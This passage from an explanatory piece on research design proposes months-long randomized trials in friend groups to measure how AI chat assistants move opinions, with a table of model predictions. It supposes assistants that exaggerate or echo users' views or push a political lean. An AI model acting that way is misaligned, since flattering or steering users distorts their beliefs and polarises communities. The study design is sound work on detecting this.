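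Longer randomized trials could measure the parameters directly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run them, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Researchers should recruit whole groups of friends, assign each group an assistant for several months, and survey everyone's opinions at regular intervals, both during those months and after the assistant is taken away. In the minimal model, once the assistant is gone, the group's average returns to its original value at a rate equal to the baseline pull, and the spread settles at a rate equal to the baseline pull plus the peer pull. Researchers could therefore estimate both pulls from the period without the assistant, then use them to estimate the net push from the period with it. They could not separate the three if the trial ended on the last day of use.

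The choice of groups matters as much as the length of the trial. The table compares the minimal model's predictions for two communities with assistants and for similar communities without them. The two communities lean in opposite directions on the same issue and have no contact with each other.

| What the assistant does | Average in the community leaning against | Average in the community leaning in favour | Spread within each community |
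|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates users' views, with a net push below the peer pull | further against | further in favour | shrinks more slowly |
| Exaggerates users' views, with a net push above the peer pull | further against | further in favour | grows |
| Echoes users and replaces some contact with friends | no change | no change | shrinks more slowly |
| Moves everyone the same distance towards "in favour" | towards in favour | further in favour | no difference |
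| Gives everyone the same answer, near neutral | towards neutral | towards neutral | shrinks faster |

Researchers who studied only the community in favour could mistake an assistant with a political lean for one that exaggerates. If they reported only the spread, the exaggerating assistant in the first row would look like the echoing assistant in the third.

Researchers would also have to publish their predictions before collecting the data, because a model with several free parameters can fit almost any result afterwards. A useful prediction specifies the size and timing of a change as well as its direction. With a net push of 0.02 and steps of two days, the minimal model predicts that a community's lean after three months will be 2.4 times its starting value without baseline pull, and 1.5 times with a baseline pull of 0.05. The lean grows in both versions, so a trial that measured only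 its direction could not distinguish between them.
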